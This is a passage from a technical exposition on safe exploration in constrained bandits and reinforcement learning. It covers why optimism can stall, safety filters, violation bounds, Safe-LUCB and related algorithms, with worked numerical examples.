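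These numbers lead to a rule of thumb. Let $\Delta$ be B's reward gap, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best certified action's, and let $s$ be C's slack. Let $\sigma_r$ be the noise in the rewards and $\sigma_c$ the noise in the readings of cost. Optimism drops B after about $2\sigma_r^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays, while certifying C takes about $2\sigma_c^2\ln T/s^2$. Optimism therefore certifies C if

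$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_r}<\frac{s}{\sigma_c}.$$

Optimism stalls if B's reward gap, divided by the noise in the reward readings, is larger than C's slack divided by the noise in the cost readings. In all four cases below, the slack is 0.2 and the noise in the cost readings is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.4 and certification takes about 115 plays.

| B's reward | Noise in rewards | Gap in units of noise | Most plays of B under optimism | Result |
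|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | Unlimited | 0 | Stall |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 51 | Stall |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 205 | C joins the set |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 205 | C joins the set |

In the last row, noisier rewards help the learner because it needs more plays to establish that B is worse than A, and those plays also measure C's cost. Improving the reward sensor without changing anything else could therefore cause a stall.

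The rule is rough because it treats every average as equal to its true mean, and averages vary in real runs. In the second row, for instance, underestimating C's cost by 0.1 would be enough to certify C after 51 plays, and the chance of such an error at that point is about 8 per cent. The rule also leaves out A's half-width. If B's reward were 0.31, the gap would be 0.38 in units of noise and C would pass the test, but the learner would have to play A about 46,000 times before it had played B often enough.

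The term $\ln T$ cancels only because both intervals use the same confidence level. Many versions of UCB let the reward bonus grow slowly with the number of rounds, so the learner returns to every action now and then. The interval for C's cost need not widen in the same way, because it changes only when the learner plays B. If the learner keeps that interval at its original confidence level, it will eventually collect 115 readings and certify C. The stall is then not permanent, though with the numbers in the second row it lasts about a billion rounds.

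### Neglecting informative actions without a constraint

Optimism neglects informative actions even when there is no constraint. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, prove this for linear bandits. Here each action, or arm, is a list of numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$ that the learner has to estimate. In their example the true weights are $\theta=(1,0)$, and there are three arms:

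$$e_1=(1,0),\qquad e_2=(0,1),\qquad x=(1-\varepsilon,\,8\alpha\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the width of the learner's confidence set. The mean rewards are 1, 0 and $1-\varepsilon$, so $e_1$ is best and $x$ is worse by only $\varepsilon$.

To be confident that $e_1$ beats $x$, the learner has to know the second weight, $\theta_2$, because $x$ would be the better arm if $8\alpha\theta_2$ were larger than $\theta_1$. It can play $e_2$, which measures $\theta_2$ directly but loses a full unit of reward each time. It can also play $x$ and compare it with $e_1$. This loses only $\varepsilon$ per play, but the two arms are so similar that the comparison takes on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ plays in a run of $n$ rounds. The total loss is then of order $\log n/\varepsilon$, which is very large when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The best possible algorithm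 plays $e_2$ instead and loses about $128\alpha^2\log n$, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

An optimistic learner gives up on $e_2$ too early. After $N$ plays of $e_2$, its optimistic value is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log n}{N}},$$

which falls to 1 when $N$ reaches $4\alpha\log n$. The optimistic value of $e_1$ is at least 1, its true value, as long as the confidence set is valid. From then on the learner doesn't play $e_2$ and has to separate the other two arms the slow way. By making $\varepsilon$ small enough, Lattimore and Szepesvári can make its regret exceed the optimum by any factor they like. They argue that Thompson sampling fails on the same example, because the probability of drawing a model in which $e_2$ is best becomes vanishingly small.

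They also calculate how much the informative arm $e_2$ reduces regret in a similar problem, where $x=(1-\varepsilon,\alpha\varepsilon)$ and $\alpha$ can now be any number above 1. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the best achievable regret is about $2\alpha^2\log n$ with $e_2$ and $2\log n/\varepsilon$ without it. For $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, these are $8\log n$ and $2{,}000\log n$.

These results concern very long runs, and Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that one might question their practical relevance. Simulations in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) suggest that the effect also appears in finite runs. On the version with $\alpha=2$, the paper's algorithms had much lower regret than the linear forms of UCB and Thompson sampling. One of them did about as well as information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from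 an action against the information it provides. The paper's tentative explanation is that its algorithms weigh an arm's estimated loss against the uncertainty about it in a similar way.

The arm $e_2$ has the same role as action B in the three-action example. It gives a low reward but is informative, and an optimistic learner drops it after a number of plays logarithmic in the length of the run. The consequences differ greatly, however, because in the linear example a learner that runs UCB and ignores all relations between the arms still has regret of only about $(2+2/\varepsilon)\log n$, so its average loss per round goes to zero. The worst-case guarantees for optimism also remain close to the best possible, although Lattimore and Szepesvári note that worst-case analysis hides the weakness.

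The two cases differ in what the learner can do after it drops the informative action. In the linear bandit, it can still play $x$, the arm it is unsure about, and learn from that. If the three-action example had no cost limit, UCB would try C almost at once and keep playing it. With the limit, the learner cannot try C, so B is its only source of information about C. Neglecting B therefore adds 0.5 to the regret in every round, rather than only raising total regret to a larger multiple of $\log n$.

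Lattimore and Szepesvári mention partial monitoring, an older setting in which optimism is known to fail. There the learner may not observe the reward of even the action it takes, so it usually has to explore more. A constrained learner has a similar problem with cost, because it can learn C's cost only from an action that it would not choose for its reward.

### If the safe set is already known

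We can test the second premise by removing it and keeping the rest. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in which the learner must never enter certain failure states. It uses a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that are dangerous.

Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which keeps the system inside the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. This set excludes failures and any state from which a failure can no longer be avoided, such as a car being too close to a wall to brake in time. The filter replaces any action that could take the system out of the set and leaves all other actions unchanged. Training starts inside the set, and the learner treats the filter as part of the environment.

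Oh and colleagues prove that the system then never leaves the safe set, whatever the learner tries. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place. If a policy is within a given distance of the best policy in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter keeps it within that distance of the best safe policy, so the filter doesn't stop the learner from matching the best safe policy in the long run.

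The filter never changes the best safe policy, because that policy takes only safe actions, so the learner can find it. No policy can do better in the filtered environment, because the filter makes every policy safe. The certified set equals the feasible set from the start, so the optimal policy is always available, as in the standard proof for UCB. On the eight-speed machine, a perfect filter would allow speeds 1 to 6, and an operator using UCB on output alone would find speed 6, which no safe learner could have certified from the original seed. Optimism can therefore work under a constraint that holds at every step, but it can fail when the learner also has to discover what is safe.

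This seems to conflict with a remark by As and colleagues, who write that safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration" and so carry no guarantee of optimality. Both claims can hold, depending on how much the filter's designer knew. The theorem requires a filter that allows everything safe. Oh and colleagues warn that restricting the learner to too small a safe set may keep it from performing well. In the three-action example, a filter that blocks C leaves the learner with A at best. If the designer never updates the filter, playing B doesn't help, because no data can change what the filter allows.

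Perfect filters are hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method does not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and their benchmark, a simulated car, has more than 40 observation dimensions. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train two approximate filters. One checks the current state against a learned estimate of safety. The other simulates the proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a known safe condition such as standing still.

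They tested both filters on two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall, with five random seeds each. The simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter based on the learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of the two comparison methods, which had no filter. One of these was a standard algorithm that ended the episode after a violation, and the other limited expected cost. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of both comparison methods.

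The experiment gives weaker support than the theorem. The filters were imperfect and the comparison methods were not known to be optimal, so equal reward doesn't show that filtering loses no reward. The knowledge of what was safe also came from training in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. A learner without a good simulator must learn this on the real system, using only actions it has already certified as safe.

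## When violations are allowed during learning

Oh and colleagues trained their safety filters in a simulator, where the learner could crash and try again. Such a learner does not have to certify that an action is safe before taking it, so the first premise of the argument fails. It can choose from the optimistic set, which contains every action that might still be safe.

On the eight-speed milling machine, that set is speeds 1 to 7. Suppose again that the operator knows the outputs. An operator who is optimistic about temperature runs speed 7, the highest-output speed in the set, and the motor reaches 83 degrees. Once the readings rule out a temperature of 80 or less, the operator drops speed 7 and moves to speed 6, the best feasible speed, which no safe operator could have certified. Finding it requires running a number of batches at 3 degrees over the limit.

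### Why the regret proof works again

Suppose each action has its own confidence interval for cost, and let $L^c_t(a)$ be the lower end of that interval. The optimistic set contains the actions with $L^c_t(a)\le\xi$. If the intervals are valid, the best feasible action $a^*$ is always in this set. The chain $f(a^*)\le U_t(a^*)\le U_t(a_t)$ from the unconstrained proof therefore still holds, and the width of the reward interval bounds the loss in each round.

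A similar step limits the violation. The learner plays $a_t$ only if $L^c_t(a_t)\le\xi$, so

$$c(a_t)-\xi\;\le\;c(a_t)-L^c_t(a_t),$$

and the right-hand side is at most the width of the cost interval at $a_t$. An action can therefore exceed the limit only by as much as the learner is uncertain about it, and each play reduces that uncertainty. The widths add up to order $\sqrt{AT}$, as they did for reward, so the average violation per round goes to zero.

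In the three-action example, let C's true cost be 0.6, which is 0.1 over the limit. The optimistic learner plays C from the start and typically drops it after about 460 readings, as before, so the total excess is about 46. Smaller violations take longer to detect and can add up to a larger total. Over 10,000 rounds, the worst case is a total of about 215, which occurs when C is about 0.021 over the limit, just too little for the learner to detect before the run ends.

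The same method solves the problem of the eight machines with unrelated temperatures. The optimistic learner tries the third machine, which a safe learner could never reach from its seed.

### From actions to policies

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, extend the argument to policies. Their learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and they assume only that some feasible policy exists. Their main algorithm, OptCMDP, keeps confidence intervals for all three unknowns. Before each episode, it searches over pairs of policies and plausible models, and picks the pair with the highest value among those that satisfy the limit.

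OptCMDP plans by solving a linear program whose variables describe how often the policy visits each state, takes each action there and moves to each next state. Planning backwards from the last step, as UCB-VI does, would not work because the best policy under a constraint may have to choose between actions at random.

With high probability, both the regret and the total violation over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps grow like $H^2\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms, a factor for the size of the problem and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. For the violation, Efroni and colleagues split the excess cost of the policy $\pi_k$ into two parts:

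$$V_c(\pi_k)-\xi=\bigl[V_c(\pi_k)-\tilde V_c(\pi_k)\bigr]+\bigl[\tilde V_c(\pi_k)-\xi\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde V_c$ is the policy's cost under the optimistic model. The first bracket is the learner's error in estimating its policy's cost, and the data from each episode reduce it. The second bracket is never positive, because the linear program enforces the limit under the optimistic model.

The paper's appendix describes the searched set as the policies that satisfy the limit under "all possible models". However, its formula includes any policy that satisfies the limit under at least one plausible model, and the proof depends on this. If policies had to satisfy the limit under every plausible model, the set could exclude the optimal policy.

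### Violations that cancel

A bound on total violation can mean two things. Suppose the motor runs at 82 degrees in odd batches and 78 in even ones. If the operator adds up the signed differences from 80, the total over 1,000 batches is zero. If only the excesses count, it is 1,000 degrees. The two measures over $K$ episodes are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-\xi\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\,V_c(\pi_k)-\xi\}.$$

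A bound on the second implies the same bound on the first, but not the other way round. OptCMDP has a bound of the second, stronger kind. Its regret bound also counts only the episodes in which the learner does worse than the best feasible policy, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than any feasible one, and in a signed sum these gains would cancel losses in other episodes.

Many practical algorithms use Lagrange multipliers, which require less computation. They weight the cost by a multiplier, subtract the result from the reward and plan as if there were no constraint. The multiplier rises after a violation and falls when there is slack. Efroni and colleagues analyse two optimistic algorithms of this kind and prove $\sqrt K$ rates for both, but only for the signed sums. They also have to assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with slack.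 They believe the weaker result reflects the method and not just their analysis, but leave the question open. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) cites later work on cancellation-free bounds for Lagrangian methods.

### Learning without a known safe action

When the limit applies at every step, letting safe steps offset violations is hard to defend, because a safe step does not undo a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2024) bounds the hard violation, defined as the sum of the excesses over all steps without such offsetting. Every state must have at least one safe action, but the learner need not know any of them. The algorithm, LSVI-AE (least-squares value iteration with aggressive exploration), assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features.

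With costs scaled so that the limit is zero, LSVI-AE plays the action with the highest value of

$$\hat Q_k(x,a)-Z_k\max\{0,\,\hat g_k(x,a)\},$$

where $\hat Q_k$ is an optimistic estimate of future reward in state $x$, and $\hat g_k$ is a lower confidence bound on cost. An action that may still be safe has $\hat g_k\le 0$ and carries no penalty. The factor $Z_k$ is at least $k$ in episode $k$ and grows with each violation, so the learner soon stops choosing actions that it knows to be unsafe. These contribute only about $2H^2\log K$ to the total violation. The rest comes from errors in the cost estimates.

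For linear costs, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ and the hard violation of order $H\sqrt{dK}$, up to logarithms. Wei and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, every algorithm has violation of at least order $\sqrt{HK}$ and regret of at least order $Hd\sqrt{HK}$, so the dependence on $K$ is the best possible in their setting. An earlier algorithm that knows a safe action in every state has the same order of regret, so allowing violations here removes the need for that knowledge but does not improve the rate.

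Over 1,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid with hazards, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9, LSVI-AE came close to the reward of an unconstrained learner at a much lower cost. A Lagrangian learner's reward improved little, and it still hit hazards. A safe step had a cost of −1 and a hazard had a cost of +1, so in the Lagrangian update a safe step cancels the increase in the multiplier from a hazard.

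### Tightening the limit over time

If rounds below the limit may offset rounds above it, a learner can reduce its cumulative violation to zero. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected total cost up to each round to stay within the limit. Its algorithm is optimistic about reward and keeps a running total for each constraint. In every round it adds the action's cost relative to the limit, plus an extra amount $\epsilon_t$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. The larger the total, the more heavily the algorithm penalizes high-cost actions.

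The tightening $\epsilon_t$ makes the learner aim slightly below the limit. The margin accumulated over $\tau$ rounds grows like $\sqrt\tau$ and eventually offsets all the early violations. The cumulative violation is zero from a certain round on, and that round does not depend on the length of the run. The tightening also reduces reward, but if some policy leaves slack $\delta$, the loss is at most $\epsilon_t/\delta$ per round, so total regret remains of order $\sqrt\tau$.

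The algorithm needs $\delta$ as an input, and its guarantee can take many rounds to start. With one constraint and $\delta=0.2$, Liu and colleagues' proven bound on the violation reaches zero only after about 3.3 million rounds. The violations themselves can reach zero much sooner. In a representative run of their simulation, which assigned patients to hospital wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources, the three violations reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds.

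Their other test had four actions and a cost limit of 0.5. The algorithm had much lower regret than a method that must satisfy the constraint in every round. However, the actions' mean costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so none exceeded the limit on average, and the test provides little evidence of how the algorithm handles unsafe actions.

In the main version, the learner also observes the cost of every action before choosing one. Liu and colleagues give a variant with similar guarantees for learners that see a cost only after acting, provided costs are linear in known features.

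### How little the learner has to find out

A learner that can observe failures does not need to map the whole boundary between safe and unsafe actions. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a system whose existing controller, called the nominal policy, may choose unsafe actions. A learned constraint replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

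Suppose the nominal policy for the milling machine always selects speed 8. The nearest safe speed is 6, so the constraint has to permit speed 6 and forbid speeds 7 and 8. Whether it permits speeds 1 to 5 makes no difference. Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the unsafe actions that the learner must exclude. They prove that a constraint containing the nearest safe actions gives the right behaviour exactly when it excludes every action in this set.

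They conclude that the learner can simply follow the nominal policy, subject to its current constraint. If the constraint wrongly permits speed 7, the operator runs at that speed and discovers the error. The opposite error is harder to correct, because if the constraint wrongly forbids speed 6, the operator runs at speed 5 and may never learn that 6 is safe. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the constraint already permits the nearest safe action, which an optimistic starting estimate would ensure.

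In their simulation of a simple hovercraft-like system, the starting estimate was cautious but grew as a Gaussian process generalized from the data. The learner collected 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final constraint left out 43 per cent of the safe state-action pairs, but its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2 per cent of the action range on average. When the nominal policy chose actions at random, the whole boundary mattered, and the learner recovered 91 per cent of the safe set from 197 samples. These results are for a fixed nominal policy. If the policy is still being learned, the critical set changes with it.

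### Optimism about rare, high costs

Caution can also hold back a learner that is allowed to break the limit. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) study constraints on the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes. Their algorithm, ORAC, trains several neural networks to estimate reward and cost, and uses disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. While exploring, it shifts each action to raise an optimistic estimate of reward and lower an optimistic estimate of cost.

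One test was a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. The average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes must not exceed 5. With a guard present 10 or 15 per cent of the time, the short route's average cost over all episodes is 3.8 or 4.7, but its worst 5 per cent of episodes all cost 20, so the long route is the right choice.

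| Chance of a guard | Existing risk-averse method | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 6 of 10 runs find the long route | 10 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In its failed runs, the existing method took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the method overestimating the cost of the long route. If they are right, the method stalled even though no rule stopped it from exploring, because it avoided the long route and so got no data to correct its estimate.

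The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. In two simulated navigation tasks, the methods' rewards differed only within the reported spread over ten runs. On the harder task, at the milder of two risk settings, ORAC's tail cost was 9.6 and the existing method's was 11.9, against a limit of 10. In a building-energy simulation, ORAC earned more reward and both methods met the limit. McCarthy and colleagues say ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment.

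### Which tasks can bear the violations

The proofs add up the sizes of the violations. This suits tasks in which small excesses do little harm and the learner can carry on afterwards, such as keeping a building within a comfortable temperature range or recommending films. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies a learner that must also estimate the limit. It suggests optimism about that limit for loosely constrained resource allocation and other tasks where some risk is acceptable. It proves that regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Violations are also acceptable when training in a simulator, whatever the final task, if the simulator is accurate enough.

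The approach does not suit tasks where a single violation can kill someone or destroy the system. A $\sqrt K$ bound makes violations rarer or smaller on average, but it lets their total grow tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. Many of them also come early, when the learner knows least. Wei and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles and healthcare as areas that need strict limits at every step, but LSVI-AE violates such limits while learning them. On the milling machine, the operator can test speed 7 if running at 83 degrees only wears the motor a little faster, but not if it burns the motor out, because then there is no second batch to learn from.

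## What a missing optimum costs in linear bandits

If one hot batch can destroy the motor, the operator must again use only certified actions. The reward lost depends on how much the operator can learn about the other actions from the certified ones. Amani and colleagues derive bounds on this loss for linear bandits.

### A linear reward and a linear limit

As in the earlier linear example, an action $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, here the settings of $d$ dials, and its mean reward is $\theta^\top x$, with unknown weights $\theta$. In every round the action must now also satisfy

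$$\theta^\top Bx\le c,$$

where the learner knows the matrix $B$ and the positive limit $c$. (Amani and colleagues minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward, which only reverses the signs.)

The cost depends on the same weights as the reward but combines them differently. The learner never observes the cost and has to infer it from rewards, but an action's own reward may give no information about whether that action is safe. For example, suppose the expected reward is $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ and the cost is $\theta_2x_1$. The reward from an action with $x_2 = 0$ depends only on $\theta_1$, but the action's cost depends on $\theta_2$.

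The learner knows that the length of $\theta$ is at most $S$ and that mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. The set of possible actions is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and it extends some distance from zero in every direction. The zero action has zero cost whatever the weights are, so the learner can safely start there.

The confidence set $\mathcal C_t$ is an ellipsoid around the current estimate of $\theta$, narrower in directions with more data. Plain optimism picks the pair $(x_t, \tilde\theta_t)$ that maximizes $v^\top x$ over certified actions $x$ and plausible weights $v \in \mathcal C_t$.

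### The regret of safety

The loss in round $t$, compared with the best feasible action $x^*$, splits into two parts:

$$\theta^\top x^*-\theta^\top x_t=\underbrace{\bigl[\theta^\top x^*-\tilde\theta_t^\top x_t\bigr]}_{\text{regret of safety}}+\underbrace{\bigl[\tilde\theta_t^\top x_t-\theta^\top x_t\bigr]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The estimation error is the amount by which the learner overrates the action it plays. Playing the action reduces this error, as in the unconstrained proof, and the errors sum to order $d\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

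The regret of safety is the true value of the best action minus the optimistic value of the chosen one. Without a constraint it is never positive because, as in the UCB proof, the learner could have picked $x^*$ together with the true weights. With a constraint, $x^*$ may be missing from the certified set. Every certified action may then have a value below the true value of $x^*$, even under the most favourable weights, and better estimates of the chosen action don't remove this loss.

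### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), keeps the regret of safety small by exploring at random before it uses optimism.

In the first phase ($T'$ rounds), the learner draws actions at random from the set where the length of $Bx$ is at most $c/S$. The length of $\theta$ is at most $S$, so the constraint value $\theta^\top Bx$ of such an action cannot exceed $c$. In the second phase, the learner plays the optimistic action from the certified set, which it updates after every round.

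The random phase is there to provide information in every direction. The learner keeps track of its information in the matrix

$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The smallest eigenvalue of $A_t$ measures the information in the direction about which the learner knows least. An optimistic learner may play similar actions again and again, so that this eigenvalue hardly grows. Random actions vary in all directions. If $\lambda_-$ is their mean square in the direction where they vary least, then with high probability the smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda+\lambda_-T'/2$ after the first phase, provided the phase is longer than a threshold of order $\log d$. Later data can only add information, so the guarantee lasts for the rest of the run.

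This limits the uncertainty about the cost of every action, including actions the learner has never tried. The confidence radius for the cost of $x^*$ is at most

$$\rho=\beta_T\,\|B\|\,L\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda_-T'}},$$

where $L$ is the greatest length of any action, $\|B\|$ is the most by which $B$ can stretch one, and $\beta_T$ sets the size of the confidence set and grows like $\sqrt{d\log T}$. The radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T'}$, as it would after $T'$ direct readings of the cost.

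### When the optimum has slack

Let $\Delta=c-\theta^\top Bx^*$ be the slack of the best action, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. The estimated cost of $x^*$ may be too high by $\rho$, and the upper bound adds another $\rho$. The learner is therefore sure to certify $x^*$ once $2\rho\le\Delta$, which holds if the first phase lasts about

$$T'=\frac{8L^2\|B\|^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda_-\Delta^2}$$

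rounds. Halving the slack makes the phase four times as long, but for a given slack its length grows only like $\log T$.

After that, $x^*$ is in the certified set in every round, and the regret of safety is never positive. Regret per round is at most 2, so total regret is at most $2T'$ for the first phase plus the estimation errors of the second phase. For large $T$ the estimation errors dominate, and the bound is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, as in linear bandits without a constraint. If the learner also keeps every earlier confidence set and uses only the weights that lie in all of them, certified actions stay certified, and the length of the first phase doesn't have to depend on $T$.

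The learner must know the slack $\Delta$, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose $T'$. If it knows neither, Amani and colleagues propose a variant of Safe-LUCB that estimates a lower bound during the first phase and ends that phase once it is long enough for the estimated bound. They give no separate regret proof for the variant, and the bound is hard to compute unless there are finitely many actions. In simulations with 15 actions in four dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, the variant performed nearly as well as Safe-LUCB with the slack known.

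### When the optimum lies on the limit

If the slack is zero, no first phase is long enough to certify $x^*$. The learner can still approach it by turning all the dials down in proportion. The action $\alpha x^*$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, has a true cost of $\alpha c$ and a confidence radius of at most $\alpha\rho$. The learner is sure to certify it if $\alpha(c+2\rho)\le c$, so it can use

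$$\alpha=\frac{c}{c+2\rho}.$$

With a limit of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.83 when the radius is 0.05 and 0.98 when it is 0.005. Since no mean reward exceeds 1, playing $\alpha x^*$ instead of $x^*$ loses at most $1-\alpha$, which is at most $2\rho/c$. The optimistic choice looks at least as good as $\alpha x^*$, so the regret of safety is also at most $2\rho/c$. This argument works only if every point on the line segment from zero to $x^*$ is an available action, so it fails with finitely many actions. Amani and colleagues assume positive slack in that case.

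The radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T'}$, so the regret of safety over the run is at most about $KT/\sqrt{T'}$, where $K$ collects the constants and a logarithm. Adding the first phase gives

$$2T'+\frac{KT}{\sqrt{T'}}.$$

A longer first phase raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $T'$ to zero gives

$$2=\frac{KT}{2\,(T')^{3/2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T'=\left(\frac{KT}{4}\right)^{2/3}.$$

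Both terms are then of order $T^{2/3}$. The estimation errors add only a term of order $\sqrt T$, so the whole bound is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds with $K=1$.

| Length of first phase | Bound on loss in first phase | Bound on regret of safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100,000 | 100,200 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31,600 | 33,600 |
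| 4,000 | 8,000 | 15,800 | 23,800 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 7,100 | 47,100 |

The average regret per round still goes to zero, but more slowly than with slack. Making a run eight times as long multiplies the regret bound by four, compared with about 2.8 for a bound that grows like $\sqrt T$. The $T^{2/3}$ bound also holds when the slack is unknown and the learner sets $T'$ as if it were zero.

Amani and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could do better. For a closely related problem, in which the constraint has its own unknown weights, *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for several later methods. These bounds depend on the slack of the known safe action instead of the slack of the optimum. So obeying a linear constraint in every round does not generally force regret to grow as $T^{2/3}$.

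### Safe-LUCB without its first phase

Amani and colleagues also ran Safe-LUCB with and without the random phase on a problem with two dials, each of which can take any setting from −1 to 1. Rounded to three decimals, the true reward and cost are

$$-0.9x_1-0.044x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.619x_1+1.638x_2,$$

and the limit is 0.9. The best action is $(-1,-1)$, with a reward of 0.944. Its cost is −2.26, which leaves a slack of 3.16.

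The learner certified the best action by the end of a first phase of 1,054 rounds. Without that phase, it still had not certified the action after 50,000 rounds, and its regret over all 100,000 rounds was much higher.

Along the direction $(-0.69,\,0.73)$, an action's cost is 1.30 times its reward, whatever the weights are. Along $(-0.73,\,-0.69)$, which points almost exactly at the best action, the cost is −2.30 times the reward. Without data in the second direction, a reward of $-r$ there is as plausible as $+r$, and would mean a cost of $2.30r$. To keep the worst plausible cost within 0.9, the learner must choose actions whose best plausible reward is at most 0.9/2.30 = 0.39. In the first direction, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.9/1.30 = 0.69.

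The optimistic learner therefore starts in the first direction. Nothing it observes there changes the figure of 0.39 for the second direction, and no mixture of the two offers more than 0.69. It never leaves the first direction, so it earns at most 0.69 per round. The estimation error shrinks towards zero, but the regret of safety stays at 0.25 in every round. (This calculation assumes a valid elliptical confidence set. The simulation used a polygonal one, which is easier to compute, so its actions may have differed slightly.)

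This is a stall in the strict sense, because the best action is reachable and random play in a small safe region is enough to certify it. Unlike in the three-action example, a large slack doesn't help optimism here, even at 3.16, because the learner takes no readings in the direction that matters.

The random phase loses much less. Its actions are spread evenly around zero and earn nothing on average, so 1,054 of them lose about 995 in total. The learner that skips the phase loses 0.25 per round, which adds up to the same loss after about 3,900 rounds and to more than 25,000 over the full run.

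### The Gaussian-process version

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the two-phase method to nonlinear rewards and constraints. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, models the reward and the constraint as Gaussian processes and observes noisy values of both. It first plays random actions from a safe seed set, then picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound on reward among those certified safe.

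They avoid the zero-slack case by measuring regret against the best action with a slack of at least $\varepsilon$, which excludes any optimum on the constraint limit. If the confidence interval for the constraint is $\mu\pm\beta\sigma$, the learner is sure to certify the benchmark action once $2\beta\sigma\le\varepsilon$ at that action. Shrinking the interval this far requires a first phase whose length is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

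The seed has to be rich enough for its data to determine the constraint everywhere. For a linear constraint, $d$ actions in independent directions are enough. A quadratic constraint on two dials requires six actions. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, the number is of order $(d+\log(T/\varepsilon))^d$, which grows quickly with the number of dials. In return, the learner can certify safe actions beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. SafeOpt can start from a seed of any size but isn't guaranteed to certify those actions.

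Amani and colleagues tested SGP-UCB on 30 random problems with 100 actions and 500 rounds each. Without the first phase, the algorithm had "almost linear regret" for every seed size because it never enlarged the certified set properly. With the phase, it beat two methods based on SafeOpt when the seed had 21 to 25 actions, but did poorly with 10 or fewer.

With the experiment's settings, the formula for the proven phase length gives more than 70,000 rounds, but the run lasted only 500. Amani and colleagues instead ended the phase once the certified set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. The experiment therefore supports exploring first, but it doesn't test the regret bound.

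### Mixing exploration into safe play

Exploration need not be confined to a block of rounds at the start. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner whose expected reward must stay above a floor $b$ in every round. The learner knows a baseline action that earns at least $b_0$, which is more than $b$. To explore, it plays a weighted average of a safe action and a random one:

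$$x=(1-\rho)\,x_{\text{safe}}+\rho\,u.$$

$\rho$ is the share of the random action $u$, and the learner keeps it small enough that the mixture stays above the floor whatever $u$ is. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline earns 2.24, the floor is 80 per cent of that, or 1.79, and $\rho$ is 0.224. The worst random action earns 0.4, and mixing it with the baseline gives 1.83, still above the floor. As the learner finds safe actions that may be better than the baseline, it mixes random actions with those instead, so exploring loses less reward.

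In the other rounds, the learner greedily plays the action that would be best if its estimates were exact. It does so in round $t$ only if the lower confidence bound on that action's reward is above the floor and the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt t$. The expected number of exploration rounds is at most of order $\sqrt T$, and the expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

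No optimism is involved, and the problem is easier than the one Safe-LUCB addresses. The limit applies to the reward itself, so the best action has the largest slack, at least $b_0-b$, and cannot lie on the limit.

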